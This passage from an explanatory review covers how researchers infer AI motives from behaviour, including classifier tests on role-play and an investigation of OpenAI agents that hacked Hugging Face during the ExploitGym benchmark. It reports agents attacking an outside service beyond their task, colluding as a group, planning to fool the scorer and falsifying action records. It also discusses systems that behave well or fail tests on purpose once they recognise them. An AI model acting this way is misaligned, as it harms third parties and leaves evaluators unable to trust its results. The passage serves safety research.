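For Llama 3.1-8B, the classifiers recovered 97% of the available information about motivations but only 16% of that about belief systems. Starace and Soule explain that one action can serve many values. For example, a character may help a stranger out of kindness, because the rules require it, or to gain an ally. Cruelty fits fewer belief systems, and the classifier identified "chaotic evil" characters 59% of the time but "lawful neutral" ones only 23%.

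The result for motivations is close to a best case, because the classifiers had advantages that an assessor of an unfamiliar system lacks. They had only four candidate motivations to choose from, and the researchers had designed the objects in the dungeon to distinguish them. The researchers also kept only games in which the model's choices fitted its assigned character well. In the final version of the experiment, the classifiers could read the character's questions, such as what a sceptre was worth, which may reveal the motivation directly.

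The 34% is also difficult to interpret because the correct answer was the outlook assigned in the prompt, even if the model didn't act on it, and no classifier can infer an outlook that didn't affect behaviour. In one example, a "chaotic evil" character reported a prison warden's abuse to the authorities, yet the scoring system rated the action 0.9 out of 1 for staying in character.

A classifier trained on one model's behaviour may be unreliable for monitoring another. The belief-system classifier put 99% of the games played by Llama 3.3-70B, the largest of the other models, into a single category. A judge that didn't know which model had played found that Llama stayed in character as well as the others did, so poor role-playing was not the reason. Retraining the classifiers on each model might restore their accuracy, but Starace and Soule did not test this.

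### When the system recognises a test

Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with unwanted goals could behave well in a test, or fail it on purpose, because doing so served those goals. The history h includes any signs that a situation is a test, so the policy π(a | h) can depend on them. The assessor then observes the system only in situations that look like tests, and may learn little about how it behaves in others, for the same reasons that limit any prediction about a changed environment.

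Suppose a system pursues a forbidden goal in 20% of the situations it takes to be real, and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 95% of tests, it will pursue the goal in 1% of them. An assessor who runs 100 tests then has a 37% chance of never seeing it do so.

The obvious experiment is to keep the task the same and vary how much it looks like a test. A change in behaviour would show that the appearance matters, but not why. A system might behave worse in a recognisable test because it treats the situation as harmless, or better because its goal is to pass.

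What a system believes about how a test is graded can matter as much as whether it recognises the test. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) investigates how this happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

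The agents knew they were being scored, and they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in an unintended way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented this check. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, although someone who saw only the behaviour might conclude that they were hiding from people.

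### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI first said on 21 July that its models had been intent on solving ExploitGym and had taken test solutions from Hugging Face, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*. In August, Wijk and colleagues judged instead that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. On both accounts the agents were trying to pass the test, but on the first they lacked answers, and on the second they lacked a way to get their answers accepted.

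The best evidence for the second account is that the agents attacked even though they already had a way to produce the answer to any of their tasks. If they had attacked only to get answers, they should have had no reason to attack. Nobody planned this as a test, but it is close to Ward and colleagues' experiment.

The agents' messages and reasoning support the same conclusion. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included their reasoning. In the days before the attack, most of the agents' messages concerned ways to make cheating look legitimate to the scorer. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents hoped records of other ExploitGym runs would reveal how the scorer worked. By 12 July, the agents had found nothing useful for tricking the scorer, and their interest in Hugging Face had dropped sharply. However,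 many of their runs also ended around then, including those of the main coordinators, so the drop is weaker evidence than the messages.

Some agents may still have wanted solutions. Someone else's legitimate solution could have helped agents that believed only a properly obtained answer would count. The investigators think this mattered less, because many agents were already confident that their own tasks were impossible.

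The group's motive may also differ from its members' motives. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on their shared message board during the attack quickly joined in. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group's research. They were also generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments. Wanting a high score for themselves doesn't easily explain this, except for agents that thought they had already failed and so had nothing to lose.

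One reader in the LessWrong discussion of the investigation gave more weight to the agents' circumstances. ExploitGym tells models to hack, and the reader noted that, by the investigators' estimate, 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. These circumstances explain why agents looked for a way to cheat, so they are compatible with the motive the investigators attributed to the agents. But they count against inferring that the same models would pursue similar goals in ordinary work. Another reader pointed out that ExploitGym's public code does penalise answers obtained in unintended ways, so the agents' false belief about the scorer was reasonable. That makes their behaviour easier to explain in terms of beliefs and goals.

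The investigators studied only agents that had used the message board, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, so they could not compare these agents with ones that faced impossible tasks but never found the board. They found false records of actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. The agents did not seem interested in altering their recorded reasoning, which makes that reasoning better evidence, but the reason an agent states may still not be what caused its action.

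Three people had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Readers on LessWrong noted that most of this work went to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, and that one analysis had understated an agent's deception.

Researchers could test the attributed motive more directly by giving new agents the same impossible tasks and a way to produce the answers, and convincing half of them that the scorer would check only the answer. If the investigators are right, the agents in that half should submit their answers and leave Hugging Face alone. If they joined an attack anyway, loyalty to the group or a general readiness to hack would be a better explanation. But the investigators could not run the model that was mainly responsible, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal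 research prototype, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and closed it even to its own researchers.
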